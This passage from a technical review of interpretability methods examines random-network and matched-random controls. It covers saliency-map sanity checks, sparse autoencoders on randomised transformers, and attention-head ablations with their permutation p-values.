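The small changes are unsurprising because the learned weights were already almost uniform. Even in the least uniform case, the effective number of tokens was about 2.99 out of 3. The weights were this uniform partly because both models compute scores between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another in the same row. The trained models used almost none of that range, so their attention maps would show almost no differences between tokens to explain.

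The experiment also couldn't show whether more selective attention would help, since neither version had it. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax and retraining the models with three seeds. Lower temperatures made attention much sharper. When they chose the temperature on validation data, the results differed from those with uniform weights by −0.95 to +1.28 points, and every interval included zero. The sharpest setting lost 2.6 to 23.7 points. These results are better evidence than the original comparison that these tasks don't need selective attention, at least with so few tokens and these ways of computing scores.

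### Random attention that still responds to the input

A study of sleep recordings illustrates why uniform weights and random matrices can give different results. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging*, used a pretrained encoder to describe each 30-second segment of a recording, then passed the sequence of segments through a transformer. With the encoder frozen, they compared an untrained transformer with a trained one:

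| Dataset | No transformer | Random transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF-20 | 67.96% | 72.87% | 77.29% |
| Sleep-EDF-ST | 65.76% | 69.62% | 68.05% |
| Sleep-EDFX | 73.94% | 77.75% | 79.45% |
| SHHS | 71.42% | 74.18% | 80.86% |

Sleep stages usually last for many segments, so mixing neighbouring segments removes isolated errors. Liu and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the trained transformer's gain to this smoothing, which its architecture provides without training. Their results only partly support this. The random transformer achieved about half of the trained one's gain on Sleep-EDF-20 and less than a third on SHHS, but outperformed it on Sleep-EDF-ST.

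Uniform averaging also helped over short windows, but over long ones it did much worse than using no transformer, while the random transformer remained accurate with windows of 50 segments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a similarity term in their theory, which they say gives similar segments more weight. However, the term describes the similarity of the outputs. With independent random query and key matrices, the expected score between two segments is zero even if they are identical. Random matrices do give similar segments similar queries, so these segments get similar mixtures. A transformer's residual connections also preserve each segment's own vector, unlike a plain average over the window, and this may account for much of the difference.

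When Liu and colleagues also trained the encoder, the advantage of a trained transformer almost disappeared. Without positional encoding, the random transformer had 79.96% accuracy on Sleep-EDF-20 and the trained one had 79.45%, and on the other three datasets the two were within half a point. As in Frozen-QK, the trainable parts could learn representations that suited the random attention.

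## Random network weights as a test of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use randomised networks as null models for explanation methods. If randomising the network barely changes an explanation, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. Researchers first ran this test on explanations of image classifiers, which is how the phrase "sanity check" entered interpretability. A 2025 study applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside transformers.

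### The tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to run before relying on an explanation method, and applied them to saliency maps. Most of these maps start from the gradient, which measures how much a class's score changes when a pixel changes slightly.

In the parameter randomisation test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with random ones, and computed the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked down, randomising more layers at each step until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

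The label randomisation test used a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images. A saliency map that looks the same for both networks can't explain what the first one learned about how images relate to their labels.

They compared maps by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the ranking of pixels. They did this once with the signed values and once with the absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the edges in an image.

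| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Sets negative signals to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

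Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found similar edges in the maps of a random network with a single convolutional layer. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used convolutional or simple feed-forward networks, and later work overturned some of the findings about which methods passed or failed.

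### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

The first dispute was about Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. A workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for Integrated Gradients, the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

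One was to include black pixels. With a black baseline, these pixels get a value of exactly zero whatever the network's weights are. If a share f of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the Spearman correlation is

3f / (3f + (1 − f)²)

Nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, which is enough to give two otherwise unrelated saliency maps a correlation of about 0.98.

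The other choice was to ignore signs. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4. Both maps were still multiplied by the brightness of each pixel, and two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had a correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included.

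*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* confirmed the result for signed maps. Adebayo and colleagues still saw a problem, because the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of the network, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map for an explanation.

The result of the test also depends on the task. If an image contains one digit on a black background, a reasonable map will highlight the digit for almost any network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture is relevant. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation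 showed this difference, so Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure was at least partly due to the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score back through the network, do badly on tests that randomise the weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important, these two methods identified the regions that mattered to the trained network much better than gradients did.

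Their explanation begins with the order of randomisation. Partway through a cascade, the network is

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which are still trained, and g for the upper layers, which are now random. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of lake, f can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore mark the lake as unimportant both before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, another image classifier, when they randomised everything above layer 12. The lake and the grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish remained visible.

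The random layers also tend to preserve the influence of large activations. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into one unit through random Gaussian weights with mean zero, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group contributes more is at most

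arctan(1/10) / π ≈ 0.03

The output itself may change completely, but the regions with large activations in φ will probably still dominate it.

Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, a network with many such connections. The class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. A faithful map should behave this way, because the network was still doing much the same thing. A transformer's residual stream also carries signals past each layer, so a map that stays similar after a researcher randomises one attention layer may correctly reflect the information that bypassed it.

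These arguments are much weaker at the end of a cascade, when φ is random too. Guided Backpropagation still failed there, so the trained lower layers can't fully explain its failure. The remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the method itself.

Binder and colleagues also showed that noise improves a method's result. SSIM multiplies a term for the patch means by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

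where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

They advised using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank methods that pass. They also suggested that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations first. They acknowledged that blurring has its own weakness, since the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

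The result of even a yes-or-no test depends on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, SplitLRP's maps had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG similarity of 0.99, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate the importance of whole regions of an image, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 under complete randomisation of both VGG-16 and the image transformer ViT-B/16, although their Spearman correlations were low. Both methods take the borders of these regions from the image, so the edges in their maps stay the same for any network.

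### Why attention maps pass easily

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applied the cascading test to HiT, an image transformer they had designed to be easier to explain. In HiT, patches exchange almost no information, and the class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. Each contribution combines a patch's attention weights and values with the weights of the final classifier. This design makes HiT less accurate. The larger version got 75.0% on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard image transformer.

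After randomisation, the rank and Pearson correlations with the original maps were both below 0.5. Jeanneret and colleagues took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. However, both correlations levelled off after the first step, which randomised only the classifier. The maps had by then lost most of their similarity to the originals, so randomising the attention layers changed little. These results therefore show that the maps depend on the classifier, but they provide little evidence about attention. Randomising each layer separately would have distinguished the effect of the attention layers from that of the classifier.

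A correlation below 0.5 isn't especially low, either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, even though the model was unchanged.

Jeanneret and colleagues have better evidence for their maps from a test of whether the highlighted patches matter to the output, which the randomisation test doesn't measure. They started from a blank image, restored the patches in order of supposed importance and recorded the probability of the predicted class. The average probability over the process was 0.57 with HiT's own maps, 0.49 with Grad-CAM and 0.40 with attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices of all layers.

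Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, randomised only the linear layers inside the attention modules of DeiT-small, so their test was more specific to attention. They concluded from example pictures that randomisation destroys their maps, but reported no measure of similarity.

Measures of similarity need care with attention maps because all the values are positive. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between an image transformer's built-in patch maps before and after complete randomisation. That looks like a clear failure, yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. If two unrelated positive maps each have a standard deviation of c times their mean, their cosine similarity is about

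1 / (1 + c²)

With c = 0.2, this is 0.96, so two fairly flat maps will have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight entirely different patches.

With a suitable measure, attention maps should nearly always pass, because replacing W_Q and W_K with random matrices changes the attention weights. In the "Mary said she" example, the weight on "Mary" might fall from 0.665 to 0.2, so the map would pass. It would also pass in the version where "Mary" has a tiny value, even though the original map was misleading there. The test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how the attention weights affect the output.

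Even a useless method can pass these tests. Suppose a program used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels at random. Its maps would change completely with any change to the weights, so it would pass both the parameter test and the label test. Passing therefore shows only that a map depends on the parameters, and nobody doubted that raw attention does.

Failing the test can also be misleading. The averaged attention maps of a trained and a random language model may look alike because the causal mask shifts attention towards early tokens in both.

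### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few recognisable parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers zⱼ, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder then reconstructs the vector as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and b is a learned constant. The hope is that each latent corresponds to one concept the model uses, such as legal terminology. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them and test the descriptions.

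Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. There were 64 times as many latents as coordinates in the residual stream, and 32 could be active for each token. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
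|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | All weights, replaced by Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | The same, except that the learned input and output embeddings stay |
| Control | The input: every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, while the network stays trained |

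The matched Gaussian weights preserve the overall size of each trained matrix, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. On several measures, the models with these weights were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, especially at larger model sizes. Someone who compared the trained model only with step 0 would therefore credit training with some differences that come only from the size of the weights.

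Heap and colleagues tested a sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read texts that activated it and describe what the texts had in common. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked and had it judge whether the marked tokens fitted the description. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

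For the largest model, the scores of the trained and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations showed a broadly similar pattern. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, so the metrics failed mainly at distinguishing trained from randomised versions of larger models. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features, and they recommended random networks as a routine baseline.

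As with the probes on random BERT networks, the scores are probably high because information in the token embeddings survives the random layers. A latent can therefore respond to "Mary" and little else, which makes it easy to describe. In the control, "Mary" has no consistent embedding for a latent to respond to.

Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract properties of the text. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't increase with depth. This simple measure distinguished the trained models from the randomised ones, although the standard measures hadn't.

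They also showed why a random layer need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose an activation is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz + noise, where z lists the features and D their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same few features are active but in new directions, and an autoencoder can in principle still find them. In other simulations, small random networks made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues left open which of the two effects matters more in a random transformer.

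Their result means we can't conclude from a high average description score that training created the features. Heap and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't show the latents of trained models are meaningless. Even in a random model, a description such as "this is the token Mary" may be an accurate account of what a latent's activations contain. We also can't draw conclusions about attention specifically, because the random versions lack the learned feed-forward networks too, whereas the random-QKV baseline for vision-language models keeps them.

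Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. In one, on one-layer transformers, description scores did distinguish trained models from random ones. In the other, on chess, autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models. They suggest that language is a special case because many concepts correspond to rare words, so its sparse structure already matches its meaning before any model processes it. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

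*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that beating a random network is a low bar and suggests other null models, including partly trained checkpoints and models with only one block re-initialised. A partly trained checkpoint would probably be a harder comparison for autoencoders, because it already contains some learned structure.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse by keeping the language model trained and fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. With a frozen decoder, the directions dⱼ are random and only the encoder learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, random projections largely determine when each latent is active, and the decoder learns the directions. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions can change during training but must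 keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others intact.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
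|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On these two measures, only the soft-frozen version does, and it is a weak example of a random baseline because its decoder can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned feature, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse.

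Description scores fit this pattern too. The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The frozen versions' strongest result comes from a test in which a classifier must recognise a concept, such as a news story's topic, from a single latent. In one setting, the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both had an accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen encoder had 0.65. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

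Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so their result can't be attributed simply to using one of the types that did worst here. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves.

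## Matched random controls for single attention heads

A network with random weights is a suitable null for the claim that training created something, but it is too crude for a claim about one attention head or a small set of heads. Almost any trained head differs from noise, so researchers need to compare it with other trained heads or compare different edits of the same model. Matched controls are random interventions that share the size, layer or other features of the real one. Three studies from October and November 2026 used such controls, and each made a narrower claim than the raw measurements suggested.

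### A head's output and its own value vector

Under a causal mask, a token can attend to itself, so a head's output for a token usually contains some of that token's own value vector. Basavaraj and Kumar, whose attention-sink measurement came up earlier, studied a proposal to remove this part, presumably because the residual stream already carries the token's own information. If y is the head's output and v̂ is the token's value scaled to length 1, the edited output is

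z = y − g (y · v̂) v̂

where g sets how much of the component to remove.

In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between a head's output and the token's own value averaged 0.483, which looks large. As a control, Basavaraj and Kumar replaced the token's own value with that of a randomly chosen earlier token, and the similarity was still 0.299, or 62% of the original. Across nine models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, earlier tokens' values accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment.

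Some of this is unavoidable, because a weighted average resembles everything that goes into it. If N values are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the output and token i's value is

aᵢ / √(a₁² + … + a_N²)

With uniform weights, the cosine between a head's output and each visible token's value is 1/√N, where N is the number of visible tokens. With four tokens it is 0.5, so a cosine of 0.5 would not indicate a special link between the output at a token and that token's own value. The null should also fall as texts get longer, and it did. In GPT-2, earlier values accounted for about three quarters of the alignment at 64 tokens and 59% at 1,024.

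The rest of the alignment may not be specific to a token's own value either. The null samples uniformly from all earlier tokens, most of which are far away, while many heads favour nearby ones. A head that attended equally to the last ten tokens would exceed this null without preferring the current one. The value of the immediately preceding token would be a better-matched null.

### Whether the effect can be measured

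Basavaraj and Kumar then removed the own-value component from one head at a time in trained models, to find out whether heads with more alignment respond differently. To check how reliable the effect was, they first measured it for each head on two separate sets of texts and correlated the two measurements across heads. If the ranking of heads changes with the texts, no other measurement can predict it well.

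| Model | Reliability of the alignment | Reliability of the effect | Correlation between alignment and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.994 | 0.419 | 0.149 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.991 | 0.531 | −0.025 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.982 | 0.666 | 0.187 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.967 | 0.632 | 0.003 |

Noise multiplies a correlation by roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Pythia-160M this factor is 0.645, and dividing by it raises the correlation from 0.149 to 0.231. This overcorrects somewhat, because the reliabilities are for half the texts while the correlation uses all of them. The standard formula for doubling the data, 2r/(1 + r), raises the reliability of the effect from 0.419 to 0.59, which lowers the adjusted correlation to about 0.19.

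In Pythia-2.8B, the correlation was zero even though the effect was fairly reliable, so noise can't explain the lack of correlation in that model. A high cosine is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when someone edits the head.

### Removing a direction during training

For their main experiment, Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a language model with 50.9 million parameters. One was ordinary, one could remove the own-value component, and one could remove a fixed arbitrary direction from each head's output. The last two learned the removal strength g. They repeated this with eight random seeds, and for each seed the three versions started from the same weights and trained on the same texts in the same order.

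| Comparison | Difference in loss (nats) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary direction and ordinary model | +0.0011 | −0.0003 to +0.0024 | 0.197 |
| Own-value direction and ordinary model | −0.0029 | −0.0040 to −0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| Own-value and arbitrary direction | −0.0040 | not reported | 0.0018 |

The last row is needed because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The benefit of 0.0029 nats is tiny, lowering perplexity by about 0.3%, but pairing by seed made it detectable.

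The control removes the same number of directions as the original edit, but usually a smaller share of the head's output. Each head's output has 64 coordinates in this model, so a random direction contains on average 1/64, or 1.6%, of the output's squared length. If the output's cosine with the token's own value is 0.48, as in GPT-2, the own-value direction contains 23%. Removing the random direction may have had no detectable effect because it removed so little. The random direction was also the same for every token, while the own-value direction varies by token. Basavaraj and Kumar acknowledge both differences and suggest removing the direction of an earlier token's value instead, which would vary by token and remove a more comparable amount.

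### Zeroing a head in the wrong place

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang describes a more basic problem with head ablation, which is that some existing code zeroes the wrong numbers. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, and the output projection W_O mixes all 768 of them into the 768 coordinates of the layer's output. The code tried to remove a head by zeroing 64 of these output coordinates, which removes part of every head's contribution and leaves the target head's contribution to the other 704 coordinates in place.

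Suppose two heads output r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1, and W_O turns them into (r₁ + r₂, r₁ − r₂).

| Intervention | Layer output |
|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) |
| Set r₁ to zero before W_O | (1, −1) |
| Set the first coordinate to zero after W_O | (0, 2) |

The last row still contains r₁ and has lost part of r₂.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and GPT-2 had to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the two methods' measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001. An ablation study with this error would look normal because the model does get worse, but the study's ranking of heads would be almost unrelated to the true one.

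Simple checks can catch such mistakes. Basavaraj and Kumar recomputed each head's output from its attention weights and values and compared it with what entered W_O. The relative error was about 0.0002 with the right layout, and at least 1.39 when they deliberately scrambled the order of the heads or left out a transpose. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes increasing numbers of heads and checks that every order of removal gives the same result once no heads are left.

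### Five heads against 1,000 random draws

With the correct method, Huang ranked the heads on 100 copying examples and tested the top five on another 100. Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer rather than accuracy, because GPT-2 already got 99.5% of the copying examples right and a head could make it much less confident without changing an answer.

Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduced its probability by about a third. The random control drew five heads from all 144, and the layer-matched control replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. Each control used 1,000 draws.

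| Heads | Average effect (nats) | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No draw reached 0.412, so p = 1/1,001 for both controls. But this result was close to guaranteed, because the rankings of all heads on the two sets of examples had a correlation of 0.974, so the top five on one set would be near the top on the other. Any model with a few consistently important heads would pass this test, whatever those heads do.

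Huang therefore tested whether the heads were specific to copying by subtracting each head's effect on simple addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference for the five heads was 0.139 nats, and removing them also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. The comparison with random heads gave p = 0.078. A larger run with 500 examples per task, planned in advance and reported regardless of outcome, gave a difference of 0.056 nats and p = 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the heads did seem specific to copying (p = 0.001).

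Three of the five GPT-2 heads can't be induction heads, even though the task is the kind induction heads solve, because they are in the first layer and an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. The five heads more likely do something that many tasks need. However, the addition task is an imperfect comparison because GPT-2 never answered it correctly. A task the model can do would be a better test of specificity.

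### Heads that look at the image

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag tested the usual way of finding "visual heads" in a vision-language model, which is to rank heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of an image. The ranking depends on whether the researcher measures attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the model's answer. Kadir and Sonntag combined these three options with two types of question and two image collections to get 12 discovery scores, then selected the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by each score.

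To find out whether the model needed the heads, they blocked the heads' attention to the image during four-way multiple-choice questions. They measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer and subtracted the drop for an unrelated photograph. They compared each set of heads with 20 random sets of two kinds:

- A layer-matched set has the same number of heads in every layer as the discovered set, but none of the same heads.
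- An attention-matched set also draws each replacement from heads in the same layer with a similar amount of attention to images. Kadir and Sonntag divided the heads into fifths by image attention and drew from the same fifth where possible.

| Where the score measures attention | Drop for the four sets | Sets that beat all layer-matched draws | Sets that beat all attention-matched draws |
|---|---|---|---|
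| Last token of the prompt | −0.009 to 0.002 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Tokens of the answer | 0.010 to 0.038 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Tokens of the question | 0.036 to 0.126 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The two strongest sets of heads came from question tokens in requests such as "Find the truck". Their drops of 0.116 and 0.126 were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average drop for 250 layer-matched sets. The two sets shared 85 heads, so their results are not independent confirmations.

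Attention matching is rather loose here, because a fifth of a layer is only about six heads, and controls are drawn from a neighbouring fifth when those run out. Stronger evidence against image attention as the explanation comes from the 100 heads with the most of it, which had a drop of −0.002, so a head can attend heavily to an image without the model depending on that attention.

Researchers also validate visual heads by steering, which forces the heads to attend to one part of an image and checks whether the model's answer shifts to match that part. None of the 12 sets steered better than its layer-matched controls, although four beat all their attention-matched ones. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The intervention was extreme, adding 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region and subtracting 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. In a small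 pilot that used 3 instead of 10,000, the two strongest sets scored 0.87 and 0.79 and beat all five of their random sets. So the failure may come from the strength of the intervention rather than the choice of heads.

### What this means for redundant visual attention

Xi and colleagues replaced attention scores with noise and, on that basis, claimed that much of visual attention is redundant. Kadir and Sonntag's results agree with this claim in one respect. The 400 random heads mentioned earlier are about a third of the model's heads, and blocking even the strongest discovered set lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 0.995 to 0.883.

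Kadir and Sonntag got a different result from a harder test, in which they put four photographs in a grid and hid only the relevant one from the selected heads. Hiding it from the sets found from question or answer tokens had 25% to 53% of the effect of greying out the photograph itself, while hiding it from random sets had almost no effect. Most heads' image attention is dispensable on such questions, but a particular tenth of the heads supplies much of the model's information about the image.

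Blocking attention from the question and answer options to the image had the full effect (0.140), while blocking attention among the image tokens had none (−0.001). This supports the earlier suggestion that noise in image-to-image attention is harmless because the image encoder has already done that processing.

Xi and colleagues chose which heads to replace by ranking them on the last token's attention. That measurement failed to identify necessary heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, so they may have replaced few of the heads that the models need. Their intervention also differs from blocking a head, which stops it from passing on anything from the image, because a head with noisy scores can still pass on an average of the image.

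*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of which tokens the heads attend to. The models had to match a marked point or shape in one image with one of four candidates in another. Zhang found 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B through which the second image attends to the first, then spread their attention evenly over the first image while keeping its total the same. The controls were ten sets of heads matched by layer and three matched by attention.

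| Task | Original accuracy | Loss with even attention | Largest loss in any control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drawn shapes | 41.2% | 17.2 points | 3.6 points |
| The same point in two photographs | 76.2% | 32.2 points | 2.4 points |
| The same part of two different objects | 46.6% | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |

For the first two tasks, the learned choice of tokens in these 32 heads is clearly not redundant. Zhang's training experiment suggests that the apparent redundancy in the last row arose because the model was making little use of the heads there. Training only these heads' query and key matrices raised accuracy on a separate set of the same kind of questions from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on having found the right heads.

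### Choosing a matched control

A control should share whatever feature a sceptic would offer as an alternative explanation.

| Alternative explanation | What the control should share |
|---|---|
| Removing this many heads always does damage | The number of heads |
| Heads at this depth matter more | The number of heads in each layer |
| The heads simply attend more to images | The layer and the amount of image attention |
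| The heads write larger vectors | The size of their contribution to the residual stream |
| The edit itself is larger | The size of the change it makes |

The property used to match the control can decide the result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating one head of the language model Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating a control matched on activation size, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating a control matched on output projection size.

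The number of draws can matter as much, because random sets give widely varying results in some models and similar results in others, and it takes several draws to find out which. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) steered audio language models towards describing one of six speakers they had heard in turn, by changing the attention of selected heads. In Ultravox, a set of 29 heads succeeded in 38% of trials. Five layer-matched random sets of the same size ranged from 1% to 65%, so a single draw could have made the selected heads look either very good or worse than random ones. In Qwen2-Audio, five draws of 34 heads all fell between 13% and 16%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also found that the spread differed between models. In Pythia-1B, the one matched set originally reported gave 36%, while eight others averaged 8%. In another model of similar size, all the draws were within about a point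 of each other.

Das also warns against computing a confidence interval for such a comparison by resampling the test questions. That interval measures how the result varies with the questions, but most of the uncertainty comes from which heads happened to be in the control.

### Why 20 draws cannot give a p-value below 1/21

The p-value formula from *Dead Salmons* also applies to random sets of heads. If the discovered set is no different from a random draw, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with 20 random sets, so it comes first one time in 21. First is the best possible result, so p cannot be lower than 1/21, however far ahead the discovered set is. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against the common shortcut of leaving the discovered set out of the count. The shortcut gives p = 0 when no random set does as well, and it understates p by about one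 divided by the number of random sets.

The floor on p becomes a serious problem with several tests. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 discovery scores, and their correction multiplies the smallest p by 12. With 20 draws, the lowest possible corrected value is 0.57. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 239 draws, and with 250 they got 12/251, or 0.048. In some designs, more draws take little extra computation. Huang measured each head's effect once and averaged those measurements in new combinations, so 1,000 draws required no further runs of the model.

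A low p should also be reported with an effect size. In the grid test, two sets found from the last token beat all 100 of their random sets (p = 0.01), but their effects were only 0.004 and 0.001 out of a possible 0.716. The random sets varied so little that almost any difference was enough to produce a low p.

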